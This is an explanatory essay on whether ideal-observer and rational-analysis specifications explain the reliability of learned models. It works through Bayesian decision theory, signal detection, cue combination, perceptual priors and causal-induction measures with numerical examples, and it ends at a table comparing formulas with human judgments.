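# Whether Ideal-Observer Specifications Explain Why Learned Models Succeed

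## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the program's outputs fit a body of data. Systems whose behaviour comes from data in this way are called learned models. Many of them are right most of the time, but it is harder to explain why.

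In vision science, a standard way to explain why people and animals see well is to compare the eye and brain with an ideal observer. Geisler (2010), in *Contributions of Ideal Observer Theory to Vision Research*, defines an ideal observer as a hypothetical device that performs a perceptual task optimally given the available information. If human vision comes close to the ideal, the structure of the problem seems to explain much of its success. It is less obvious whether a trained network's reliability calls for the same sort of explanation, since nobody designed the network's computation from an ideal.

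### Three questions about a network that is usually right

Reliability is the rate at which a model's outputs are correct over a stated range of conditions. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the main object in a photograph. Someone checks 1,000 of its estimates with a tape measure and finds 950 within 10% of the true distance. Counting those as correct, the network's reliability is 95% for photographs like those in the test.

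The first question is what makes a single answer correct, which is that it matches the tape measurement. The second is why 95% of the answers are correct, which the tape measurements don't explain. The third is what justifies relying on the next answer, which may be for a photograph from a different camera.

A model can give correct answers for reasons that don't justify relying on it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the pictures of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network distinguished them by the weather. Its answers on those pictures were correct for a reason that had nothing to do with tanks, so nobody should have relied on it in battle.

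Facts about the tanks determine whether an answer is correct, not an ideal observer. An ideal observer may help explain why the answers are mostly correct, by showing that the pictures contain enough information and that the network uses it about as well as possible. It may also support relying on the network, by showing in which conditions the same procedure should keep working. But it has to be the ideal for the right problem. In the collected pictures, the weather perfectly predicted the correct answer, so a procedure that relied on the weather was optimal for those pictures. The network fell short of the ideal for tanks in the field.

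### A criterion and an ideal observer

A specification defines the problem a system should solve: what is unknown, what evidence the system gets, how the evidence depends on the unknown, and how much loss each error causes. An ideal observer is the procedure that solves a specified problem with the lowest possible expected loss, given the evidence. A correctness criterion is only a rule for marking a single output right or wrong, and it leaves open how best to produce outputs.

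Sorting a list of numbers has a criterion for success but involves no uncertainty. An output is correct if it contains the same numbers as the input and no number comes before a smaller one, which anyone can check without knowing how to sort. The input completely determines the correct output, so a perfect score is possible, and many quite different procedures achieve it. Calling each of them an ideal observer for sorting would only restate that they never make a mistake. A proof about a procedure's steps explains far more about why it succeeds.

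An object's image on the retina changes in size with distance, as Egan notes in *Vision*, an encyclopedia entry. Objects also differ in size, so one image fits many combinations of size and distance. The tape measure still supplies a criterion for whether a judgment of distance is correct, but measuring the distance does not determine what someone should conclude from the photograph alone. Someone can guess correctly by luck, or use the evidence faultlessly and still be wrong.

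### Bayes' rule and expected loss

An example with invented numbers makes this precise. A photograph shows either a full-sized car 20 metres away or a 1:18 scale model about 1.1 metres away. Both produce images of the same size. The one further clue is that the background tends to blur when a camera focuses on something close. Suppose that 1,000 such photographs include 800 of real cars and 200 of models, and that the background is blurred in 10% of the photographs of real cars and 90% of those of models.

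The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, here 0.2 for "model" and 0.8 for "real car". The likelihood is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis: a blurred background has probability 0.9 given a model and 0.1 given a real car. Prior and likelihood together make up what Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, call the generative model, a probabilistic description of how states of the world produce the evidence. Bayes' rule turns them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

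p(s | x) = p(x | s) p(s) / p(x)

Here s is the state of the world and x is the evidence. For a photograph with a blurred background, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "model" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "real car". The denominator, p(x), is their sum, 0.26, so the posterior probability of a model is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Counting gives the same result, since 260 of the photographs have blurred backgrounds and 180 of those show models. Of the 740 photographs with sharp backgrounds, only 20 show models, which is under 3%.

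If all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal observer picks the more probable state. It answers "model" when the background is blurred and "real car" when it is sharp. It misclassifies 80 real cars and 20 models, and gets the other 900 photographs right. No procedure with the same evidence does better on average, so a network that scored 90% on this task would have no room to improve. The same score at sorting would indicate a fault, because sorting can be done without error.

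Mistakes seldom cost the same, though. The loss L(s, a) is the cost of giving answer a when the true state is s, and the expected loss of an answer is its loss averaged over the posterior:

R(a | x) = Σₛ L(s, a) p(s | x)

Suppose the answer decides whether a vehicle brakes. Mistaking a real car for a model carries a loss of 10 units, and mistaking a model for a real car carries a loss of 1. With a blurred background, the expected loss is 10 × 0.31 = 3.1 for answering "model" and 0.69 for answering "real car". So the ideal observer answers "real car" every time. It classifies 800 photographs correctly instead of 900, but the total loss over the collection falls from 820 units to 200. An ideal observer is best relative to a loss, and the procedure with the lowest expected loss need not be the one with the most correct answers. The form of the loss also matters for numerical answers. When the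 task is to estimate a quantity such as distance and the loss is the squared error, the best answer is the mean of the posterior, as Kersten and Mamassian explain.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) gave an influential account of where this kind of analysis fits among other explanations. He argued that we have to understand an information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

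The computational level is the most abstract of Marr's levels, and it describes what a device does and why. A cash register, for example, adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers think is fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending on it back to zero. These are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, which Marr says define addition.

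A specification can look complete and still depend on an unstated assumption. Taken purely as algebra, the four properties do not quite single out addition. An operation that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root of the total has all four, and it would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. The shopper's rule about two piles excludes this operation only because a shopper who pays twice adds the two payments in the ordinary way.

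The next level is representation and algorithm. The register might use Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when a column's sum exceeds 9. The last level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a machine made of wires and transistors. The levels are only loosely coupled, so knowing one leaves many possibilities for the others.

Later users of Marr's levels often keep the "what" of the computational level and drop the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, criticize most commentators for this. They illustrate the "why" with edge detection. Early visual processing computes something like a second derivative of the image, which picks out abrupt changes in brightness. This is useful because abrupt changes in reflected light often lie along the edges of objects. Without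 this fact about the world, one could still describe the computation but not explain why it finds edges. Research on the internal workings of neural networks has also kept the "what" without the "why". Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, present the computational level as a mathematical description of a system's goal, in terms of the desired transformation from inputs to outputs, with no separate account of why that transformation suits the environment.

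Marr wanted theories stating that what a system computes is "optimal in some sense or is guaranteed to function correctly", so the "why" does not have to be an ideal observer. For the cash register and the sorting procedure, the theory can guarantee correct results. No such guarantee is possible when judging distance from one photograph, so optimality is the natural thing to look for in that case.

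### Where the idea comes from

The modern ideal observer predates Marr's book. Kersten and Mamassian trace it to the 1950s, when Peterson, Birdsall, Fox, Tanner, Swets and others developed a general theory of how well any receiver can detect a signal in noise. Green and Swets described the theory and its first uses in hearing and vision in a 1966 book. In the late 1970s Horace Barlow extended the method to higher-level tasks such as seeing symmetry in patterns, and by the 1990s researchers were applying it to object perception, reading and motor control.

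The psychologist John Anderson (1988), in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, credits Marr with the idea of extending this style of explanation to memory and thought. A fuller treatment came in 1990, when Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, worked through memory, categorization, causal inference and problem solving. Rational analysis has six steps:

1. State precisely what the goals of the cognitive system are.
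2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Make the fewest possible assumptions about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal under these assumptions.
5. Compare the predictions with the experimental literature.
6. If they are off, revise and go round again.

Anderson's analysis of memory illustrates the steps. The goal is to retrieve what is needed. C_P is the loss from retrieving a useless memory, and C_R is the loss from missing a needed one. If P is the probability that the next memory is needed, the best policy is to go through memories from most to least probable and stop when P × C_R falls below (1 − P) × C_P. This is an expected-loss rule like the one in the car example. To describe the environment, Anderson borrowed a statistical model of how a library book's past loans predict future ones, and derived from it the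 known shape of the curve by which practice speeds up recall. Anderson argues that the environment, rather than the mechanism of memory, is the real explanation of the curve.

The 1988 paper applied the same argument to the neural-network models of the time, which sorted experiences into categories without instructions to do so. Anderson thinks the interesting fact is that objects in the world fall into groups, so any system that predicts their properties well will form categories. He treats the underlying assumption, that cognition is optimally adapted, as an empirical hypothesis to be judged by its predictions. He does not base it on evolution, which often does not optimize.

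### What training changes

The designer of a cash register knows why it should add and builds it accordingly. As Zednik points out, the developers of a learned model decide less. They choose the architecture (the general layout of the network), the learning algorithm, the data, and the training objective, which is the quantity that training reduces, such as the average squared error of the distance estimates. They do not usually choose the parameter values, so they do not wholly determine how the network solves the problem.

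One can apply Marr's levels to the learning process or to the finished network, and Davies and Khakzar warn that these are distinct. For the learning process, the goal might be to find actions that earn a high reward, the algorithm is the learning algorithm, and the implementation is the software. For the finished network, the algorithm is whatever the network does with an input. A complete account of the learning process still leaves open what the network represents and which steps it carries out.

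The distance network shows how large the gap can be. Its developers supplied photographs and measured distances, but nobody wrote down a prior over object sizes or a likelihood for blur, or derived the best estimate from them. Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish Marr's theories, which describe the function a system actually computes, from Bayesian models, which describe the function it should compute and assume that the real system approximates it. An engineer can consult a cash register's design to see what it computes, but someone has to test whether a trained network approximates the function it should compute.

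### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

The strong thesis is that nobody can explain a learned model's reliability without an ideal observer. An explanation would have to state the problem, derive the best solution and show that the model comes close to it. The weak thesis is that an ideal observer explains a model's reliability in some cases and something else explains it in others.

Kersten and Mamassian come close to the strong thesis when they write that, with noisy and ambiguous sensory input, "probabilistic methods are required to understand how reliable decisions can be made". But their claim does not require a full ideal observer. Chater and Oaksford, in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, describe rational analysis as an empirical programme that attempts to explain why the cognitive system is adaptive. The weak thesis requires only that such an attempt can succeed for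 one ability and fail for another.

Sorting is a counterexample to the strong thesis in its unrestricted form. A network that had learned to sort would be reliable, and mentioning an ideal would add nothing to a proof that its steps work. The thesis is worth discussing only for problems with uncertainty. A single reliable network would be a clear counterexample there if someone could fully explain its success from its data, its architecture or its internal steps, without referring to the best possible solution.

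Establishing the weak thesis requires one clear success. A high score is not enough, because the ideal must also let us predict something we could not learn from the score, such as which mistakes the network will make. In 1,000 car photographs, a network that matches the equal-cost ideal should mistake about 80 real cars for model cars, all with blurred backgrounds, and about 20 model cars for real ones, all with sharp backgrounds.

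## Deriving the ideal observer for a perceptual task

The car photograph example included every number the ideal observer needed. In a real perceptual task, a researcher has to measure or assume those numbers. Researchers usually complete the specification, from the hidden quantity to the penalty for each error, before working out the best response to each possible piece of evidence.

### Detecting a known signal in noise

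A listener hears a short burst of hiss and has to decide whether it contains a faint tone. The hidden quantity is whether the tone is present. Suppose that half the bursts contain it, that the listener knows its exact waveform, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The evidence is a series of sound-pressure samples. Each sample xᵢ includes Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ. When the tone is present, it adds a known amount sᵢ to the sample.

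With equal priors and costs, the ideal observer picks whichever hypothesis makes the samples more probable. If the noise in one sample is independent of the noise in the others, the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

ln [p(x | tone) / p(x | no tone)] = (Σ xᵢsᵢ − ½ Σ sᵢ²) / σ²

Only the first sum depends on what the listener heard. So the ideal observer multiplies each sample by the amount the tone would add there, sums the products, and answers "tone" if the total exceeds ½ Σ sᵢ².

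Noise makes this total vary from burst to burst. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the total's average with the tone and its average without the tone, measured in standard deviations. For the ideal observer, d′ equals √(Σ sᵢ²) / σ. A tone that adds 1 unit to each of four samples, in noise with a standard deviation of 1, gives a d′ of 2, and the ideal observer is right about 84% of the time.

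Nobody can look up the corresponding total inside a human listener, but the listener's answers reveal d′. ASA Standards, the standards programme of the Acoustical Society of America, gives the formula for a yes-or-no task, which amounts to

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who detects 84% of the tones and reports a tone in 16% of the empty bursts has a d′ of about 2. Someone who says "tone" more readily, detecting 98% of the tones but reporting one in 50% of the empty bursts, also has a d′ of about 2, despite being right only 74% of the time. The prior and the penalties for errors determine how readily an observer should say "tone", but they don't affect d′. If only one burst in ten contained a tone, the ideal observer would say "tone" less readily, detecting just 46% of the tones with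 false alarms in about 2% of the empty bursts, but its d′ would still be 2.

In 1958 Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall proposed a way to compare a real observer with the ideal. They defined efficiency as the squared ratio of the two sensitivities:

η = (d′ observed / d′ ideal)²

If a listener has a d′ of 1 and the ideal observer has a d′ of 2, the listener's efficiency is (1/2)², or 25%. An ideal observer that received only one of the four samples would also have a d′ of 1, so in this example an efficiency of 25% means that the listener does as well as an ideal observer with a quarter of the evidence.

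Ignoring three of the four samples would bring d′ down to 1, but so would an ear that added its own noise, with three times the variance of the noise in the sound, even if the listener used all four samples perfectly. *Ideal Observers and Efficiency* (Gold, Abbey and colleagues, 2009) explains that an efficiency below 100% implies that information was lost somewhere between the stimulus and the response. The figure alone doesn't show where. To find out, researchers can add known stages of processing to the ideal observer one at a time. In vision, they might start with the filtering by the cornea and lens. If efficiency rises when a stage is added, that stage accounts for part of the loss.

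Efficiency also allows a fair comparison between tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose the tone becomes fainter, so that the ideal observer's d′ falls from 2 to 1 and the listener's from 1 to 0.5. The listener makes more mistakes, but efficiency stays at 25%, so the fainter tone accounts for the extra mistakes. Gold and colleagues note that the ideal observer is often a poor model of human performance, and that researchers mostly use it as a benchmark because the ways people depart from it are informative. People come much closer to it in some other tasks.

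### Combining sight and touch

Someone looks at a small ridge while holding it between finger and thumb, and has to judge its height. The hidden quantity is the height S. The evidence is a pair of noisy estimates, x_V from vision and x_T from touch. Assume that both are right on average, that their noise is Gaussian and independent, with variances σ_V² and σ_T², and that every height is equally probable beforehand. The cost is the squared error. The posterior is then also Gaussian, so its mean and its peak coincide, and finding the peak gives the best estimate. The logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

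−(x_V − S)² / 2σ_V² − (x_T − S)² / 2σ_T²

Setting its slope to zero gives (x_V − S)/σ_V² + (x_T − S)/σ_T² = 0. Solving for S gives a weighted average of the two estimates, in which each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance:

Ŝ = w_V x_V + w_T x_T, with w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²) and w_T = 1 − w_V

The variance of the combined estimate is 1 / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²), which is always smaller than that of either sense alone.

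Suppose sight gives an estimate of 55 mm with a variance of 1, and touch gives 53 mm with a variance of 4. The reciprocals of the variances are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 53 = 54.6 mm. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and its standard deviation is about 0.89 mm, compared with 1 mm for sight alone. A plain average would have a standard deviation of about 1.12 mm, which is worse than ignoring touch. A second sense also helps when the first fails because, as Ernst (2006) points out, either estimate can stand in for the other.

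In an experiment published in 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people follow this rule. Four observers judged the height of a simulated ridge, about 55 mm tall. They saw the ridge as a pattern of random dots, viewed in depth through special glasses, and felt it with finger and thumb through two force-feedback devices. The experimenters could make vision less reliable by scattering the dots in depth. On each trial, an observer examined two ridges in turn, for one second each, and said which was taller.

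The experimenters began by measuring each sense alone. The threshold was the difference in height at which observers picked the taller ridge 84% of the time, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the observer's height estimate from that sense. For touch, it was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight, it rose from 4% without added noise to 20% with the most noise. Substituting the squared thresholds for the variances gives a predicted ideal weight for sight that falls from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as the noise increases.

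The next trials used both senses, and the seen and felt heights of one of the two ridges secretly differed by up to 6 mm. If that ridge looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall, and an observer judged it equal to an ordinary ridge of 56.8 mm, sight had a weight of 0.8. The weights Ernst and Banks found this way were close to the predicted ones at each level of noise. The thresholds with both senses were also close to the predictions.

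The weights are stronger evidence than the thresholds, because the ideal observer gains little precision from combining two senses when one is much better than the other. Without added noise, for example, the predicted threshold falls only from 4% to about 3.6%. The weights should change more than fivefold, and the experimenters had predicted them from the single-sense trials with no free parameters. Observers received no feedback, and none of them noticed the conflicts. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so they could not have settled on one pair of weights for the whole session.

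The result also explains an older observation. When people grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that makes it seem rectangular, they perceive a rectangle. Earlier researchers took this as a sign that vision simply dominates touch. According to the rule, vision dominates when it is much more precise than touch, and touch takes over when vision is poor enough.

The derivation assumes that both senses are measuring the same object. The conflicts in the experiment never exceeded 11% of the height, and Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) point out that the near-optimal results came from visual and touch signals that coincided in space. If an object looked 55 mm tall and felt 90 mm tall, the best explanation might be that the hand was holding a different object. An ideal observer for that situation would have to treat the number of objects as another unknown, and it would not always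 average the two estimates.

### A prior that produces illusions

The prior had almost no effect on judging the ridge because the evidence was fairly precise. It has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for a moving edge. A long straight edge seen through a small window shows only its motion perpendicular to its length, because sliding along its length changes nothing in view. Vision scientists call this the aperture problem. The visual system starts with local measurements like these and has to combine them.

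People make some odd mistakes when judging motion. When a narrow rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally if the contrast is high, but diagonally if the rhombus is faint. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at either contrast. Older theories proposed different rules, such as averaging the motions perpendicular to each edge or finding the one velocity consistent with all of them. Each rule fits only some of these displays.

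Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, replaced the rules with a single ideal observer. The hidden quantity is the velocity of the pattern, and the evidence is the way brightness varies across the image and over time, with Gaussian noise. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, so slow motion is more probable than fast motion. For a pattern moving along a line at speed v, their formula reduces to

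v̂ = v × C / (C + σ²/σ_p²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, σ_p is the spread of the prior, and C measures how steeply brightness varies across the image and grows with the square of the contrast. If σ²/σ_p² is 1 and C is 9, the ideal observer's estimate is 90% of the true speed. Reducing the contrast to a third lowers C to 1 and the estimate to 50%. People also see faint patterns as slower, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

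The same reasoning applies to the rhombus. Each edge is compatible with a line of velocities, and noise blurs that line into a band. The bands for a narrow rhombus are almost parallel, so at low contrast they overlap over a long stretch, and the prior favours the slow end of it, which corresponds to diagonal motion. The bands for a fat rhombus cross at a wide angle, so they overlap only in a small region and the prior has little effect.

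To test this, the researchers showed three people a series of faint rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion. The reported direction shifted gradually, as the ideal observer predicts. The model has one free number, the ratio σ/σ_p, which the researchers set by hand for each experiment, so a close fit is not very impressive. It is more impressive that the experiments could have refuted the model, since no value of the ratio makes it predict that people will see narrow rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, or faint ones more accurately than bold ones.

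The model also reproduces several published illusions involving plaids, which are two overlapping sets of moving stripes. It predicts the perceived speed of a single set of stripes less well. People's speed judgments in that case depend mainly on the ratio of the contrasts compared, but the model also predicts an effect of overall contrast. A later version that used each person's perceived contrast instead of the physical contrast fit the data better. *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception* (Stocker and Simoncelli, 2005) refined the model further to cover how judgments vary from trial to trial.

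Geisler, in a commentary on the 2002 paper, thought the results suggested that human vision may be closer to optimal than researchers had believed. That conclusion depends on whether slow motion is in fact more common. Weiss and colleagues admit that they had no direct evidence for their prior, so they could be accused of choosing it to fit the illusions. The prior is hard to check because, as *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* explains in its review, the speeds that reach the retina depend on movements of the body, head and eyes as well as on the scene.

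### Measuring the prior in photographs

Edge orientation is much easier to measure because it only requires a photograph. Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli (2011) used such measurements to compare people's prior over orientations with how often each orientation occurs in the world.

Five observers, including two of the study's authors, viewed pairs of displays made of about 37 small striped patches and said which display was tilted further clockwise on average. In a low-noise display, all the patches had the same orientation. In a high-noise display, their orientations varied around an average, with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. Comparing two displays of the same kind measures the precision of the judgments but not their bias, because any bias affects both displays and cancels out. Comparing a low-noise display with a high-noise one reveals the bias, because an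 ideal observer relies more on its prior when the evidence is worse.

Observers judged the noisy displays to be closer to vertical or horizontal than they were, by up to 12 degrees. Tomassini, Morgan and Solomon, in *Orientation Uncertainty Reduces Perceived Obliquity*, used the same approach of increasing the variance of the orientations and also found biases for vertical and horizontal. In the 2011 experiment the bias almost disappeared at 45 degrees, although people's judgments are least precise there. This looks odd until one derives the estimate. If m is the measured orientation and σ² the variance of the noise, the peak of the posterior lies at

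θ̂ = m + σ² × (slope of ln p(θ) at θ̂)

The bias depends on how steep the prior is as well as on the noise. If oblique edges are the rarest, the prior is lowest at 45 degrees, where it is flat and so does not bias the estimate.

The researchers worked backwards from the judgments to recover the prior that would best explain each observer's biases. All five priors peaked at vertical and horizontal. They then measured the orientations of the clear edges in 653 photographs of natural scenes and found peaks in the same places, of similar height. An ideal observer given the distribution from the photographs, with no fitting to the biases, predicted the pooled judgments slightly better than one given the recovered prior. An observer that considered all orientations equally probable would have shown no bias, or a small one in the opposite direction.

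Five people is a small sample, and photographs only roughly record what reaches the eye. But the prior comes from the environment, so nobody could have chosen it to fit the errors. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* reports that vertical and horizontal edges outnumber oblique ones in both natural and human-made surroundings, and *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* mentions similar biases in AI systems trained on naturalistic films.

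### Why a matching prior makes an observer reliable

A prior that causes illusions can still explain success, because it makes the average judgment better even though it makes some judgments worse. In the speed example at low contrast, suppose that objects' velocities along a line have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and that the measurement noise also has a variance of 1. An observer who reports the raw measurement has a mean squared error of 1. The ideal observer reports half the measurement, which underestimates the speed of fast objects but reduces the mean squared error to 0.5.

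Now suppose the same observer moves to a place where the velocities have a variance of 9. Halving the measurement now produces an average squared error of 2.5, which is worse than using no prior. The computation is the same, but it fits this environment less well. As with edge detection, the explanation of success has to include a fact about the environment. *How long did it last?*, an article on the perception of time, likewise says that the preference for slow speeds in human vision can mislead people in unusual conditions, but that such assumptions improve performance in ordinary ones.

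### Choices that change the ideal

Each step of the derivation involves choices, and some of them greatly affect the result. For example, we derived the weights for sight and touch by assuming that their errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the ideal observer in the worked example would ignore touch, giving sight a weight of 1 and touch a weight of 0. Independence is plausible for an eye and a hand, but less so for two cues in the same image. *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes* warns that models developed with simple artificial scenes often generalize poorly to natural ones.

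The prior depends on which environment the researcher has in mind. Girshick and her colleagues spread their test orientations around the half circle, so the best prior for the experiment would have been nearly flat. An ideal observer with that prior would have avoided the systematic errors their observers made, but the same answers were close to ideal for the orientations found in the photographs.

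The most important choice is what to count as available evidence. In the tone example, the evidence was the sound arriving at the ear, and a listener with a d′ of 1 was 25% efficient. If the ear passes on only one of the four samples, a researcher could equally well count that one sample as the evidence. The ideal observer's d′ would then also be 1, and the same listener, giving the same answers, would be 100% efficient. The 25% measures the efficiency of the whole listener, including the ear, while the 100% measures only the processing after the ear.

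Ernst and Banks took the noise in each person's sight and touch as given and tested only whether the person combined the two estimates as well as possible. Someone with poor eyesight and a poor sense of touch could still pass that test perfectly. The result shows that people combine the two senses well, but not how much information each sense loses beforehand.

Weiss and colleagues derived their observer for instantaneous measurements, so it gives the same answer however long a pattern stays in view. But people make smaller errors with some plaids when they see them for longer. An observer that accumulated measurements would also make smaller errors, because more evidence reduces the prior's influence.

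A researcher can also derive an ideal observer that lacks evidence the real observer has. For example, an ideal observer given only the flat image might have a d′ of 1, while a person who sees the scene in depth has a d′ of 1.4 in the same task. The person's efficiency would then be 196%. Gold and colleagues explain that an efficiency above 100% implies that the person is using information the ideal observer did not receive.

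## Deriving the ideal learner of causes from observed events

A learner can see and feel the height of a ridge but cannot perceive a causal link. Someone who gives a patient a drug can watch the patient recover without seeing the drug cause the recovery. The learner has to infer whether the drug works by comparing how often patients recover with it and without it.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, describe a laboratory that injects mice with a chemical to test whether it makes them express (activate) a gene. Some mice express the gene without the injection. The evidence is four counts: how many injected mice do and don't express the gene, and how many uninjected mice do and don't. Suppose 6 of 8 injected mice express it, compared with 4 of 8 uninjected mice. The hidden quantities are whether the chemical has any effect and how strong the effect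 is. Psychologists have proposed several formulas for the best judgment from these counts, and the three best known often give different answers.

### The difference between two rates

The simplest formula is ΔP ("delta-P"), the rate of the effect with the cause minus its rate without the cause:

ΔP = P(e | c) − P(e | no c)

Here e is the effect and c is the candidate cause. For the chemical above, ΔP is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If 8 of 8 mice express another gene after an injection of another chemical, and 6 of 8 express it without the injection, ΔP is also 0.25.

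Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, objected that ΔP measures only how two events vary together. In one example, a doctor tested Cheng for food allergies by scratching a grid on Cheng's back and putting a different food on each scratch. Hives appeared at every spot, but Cheng turned out to be allergic to the scratches, so the hives would have appeared without any food. ΔP was therefore zero for every food, yet the doctor did not conclude that Cheng had no food allergies. Because the scratches alone caused hives, the doctor could not tell whether any of the foods would too. Researchers would have the opposite problem if they tested a headache drug on people without headaches, because the drug would have nothing to relieve.

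### Causal power and the noisy-OR

Cheng's alternative starts from an assumption about how causes combine. Let w₀ be the probability that the background causes make a mouse express the gene, and w₁ the probability that the chemical does. Each gets an independent chance to produce the effect, and nothing else can produce it. An injected mouse then fails to express the gene only if both causes fail, so

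P(e | c) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) = w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁

Computer scientists call this rule a noisy-OR. If both strengths are 1, the effect occurs whenever either cause is present. Lower strengths make each cause unreliable.

For uninjected mice, the rate is simply w₀. Subtracting it from the rate for injected mice gives ΔP = w₁(1 − w₀). Dividing by 1 − w₀ then gives the strength of the chemical, which Cheng calls its causal power:

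power = ΔP / (1 − P(e | no c))

The first chemical has a power of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, and the second has a power of 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. In the first experiment, about four of the eight injected mice would have expressed the gene anyway, and the chemical changed two of the other four. In the second, about six would have expressed it anyway, and the chemical changed both of the others.

In the allergy test, the formula becomes 0 / 0, which is undefined, consistent with the doctor's refusal to draw a conclusion. For a cause that prevents an effect, Cheng divides −ΔP by the base rate, P(e | no c), because the cause can prevent the effect only in cases where the effect would otherwise have occurred.

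The formula also justifies people's seemingly biased tendency to give more weight to how often the effect occurs with the cause than to how often it occurs without it. In the first experiment, if one more injected mouse expressed the gene, the chemical's power would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If one fewer uninjected mouse expressed it, the power would rise only to 0.6, although both changes raise ΔP by the same amount.

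### Causal support

The second chemical's causal power of 1 rests on what happened to about two mice, which could easily be a coincidence. Neither ΔP nor causal power reflects this risk, since both depend only on rates. If the laboratory repeated the first experiment with ten times as many mice and found the same rates, ΔP would still be 0.25 and causal power would still be 0.5.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum trace the problem to what the two formulas estimate. Both give the value of w₁ that makes the data most probable, assuming that the chemical has some effect. The noisy-OR leads to causal power, and ΔP follows from assuming that the chemical adds a fixed amount to the probability of the effect. Tenenbaum and Griffiths, in *Structure learning in human causal induction*, had already pointed out that both theories take the existence of the link for granted. A learner may first want to know whether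 there is a link. For this question, Griffiths and Tenenbaum propose causal support:

support = ln [P(data | link) / P(data | no link)]

Positive values are evidence for a link, and negative values are evidence against one. If a link and no link were equally probable before seeing the data, the ratio inside the brackets is also the odds in favour of a link afterwards.

The smallest complete experiment has two mice. Suppose that the injected one expresses the gene and the other doesn't. The strengths w₀ and w₁ are unknown, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally probable. Without a link, both mice depend only on the background causes, and the probability of the data is w₀(1 − w₀). The average of w₀ is 1/2 and the average of w₀² is 1/3, so

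P(data | no link) = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

With a link, the injected mouse follows the noisy-OR, and the probability of the data is

(1 − w₀) × [1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)] = (1 − w₀) − (1 − w₀)²(1 − w₁)

The averages of (1 − w₀) and (1 − w₁) are both 1/2, and the average of (1 − w₀)² is 1/3. This gives

P(data | link) = 1/2 − (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3

The data are twice as probable with a link as without one, so the support is ln 2, or about 0.69. An ideal learner who began with even odds would now give a link a probability of two thirds.

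The same method works for larger experiments.

| Injected mice expressing the gene | Uninjected mice expressing it | ΔP | Causal power | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 60 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.37 |
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | undefined | 0.31 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | −2.20 |

The odds in favour of the first chemical are only about 3 to 2 with 16 mice, but almost 80 to 1 with 160 mice and the same rates. The last two rows both have a ΔP of zero, but one is stronger evidence against an effect than the other. When no mouse expresses the gene, the chemical has clearly failed to produce expression in any of the eight treated mice. When every mouse expresses it, including the untreated ones, any effect of the chemical would be hidden, so the result shows very little either way.

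### Which formula fits human judgments

In 1997, Marc Buehner and Patricia Cheng showed people 15 combinations of rates, and in 2000, Klaus Lober and David Shanks ran further experiments. The two groups disagreed about whether people estimate causal power. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reanalysed both sets of results and added an experiment in which 108 students rated chemicals from 0 (doesn't cause a gene to be expressed at all) to 20 (causes it every time). The table gives the correlation between each formula's predictions and people's average ratings of generative causes, which produce an effect rather than prevent it.

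| Human judgments | ΔP | Causal power | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buehner and Cheng, one case at a time | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.968 |
| Lober and Shanks, summarized counts | 0.980 | 0.581 | 0.994 |
| Griffiths and Tenenbaum, summarized counts | 0.943 | 0.660 | 0.952 |

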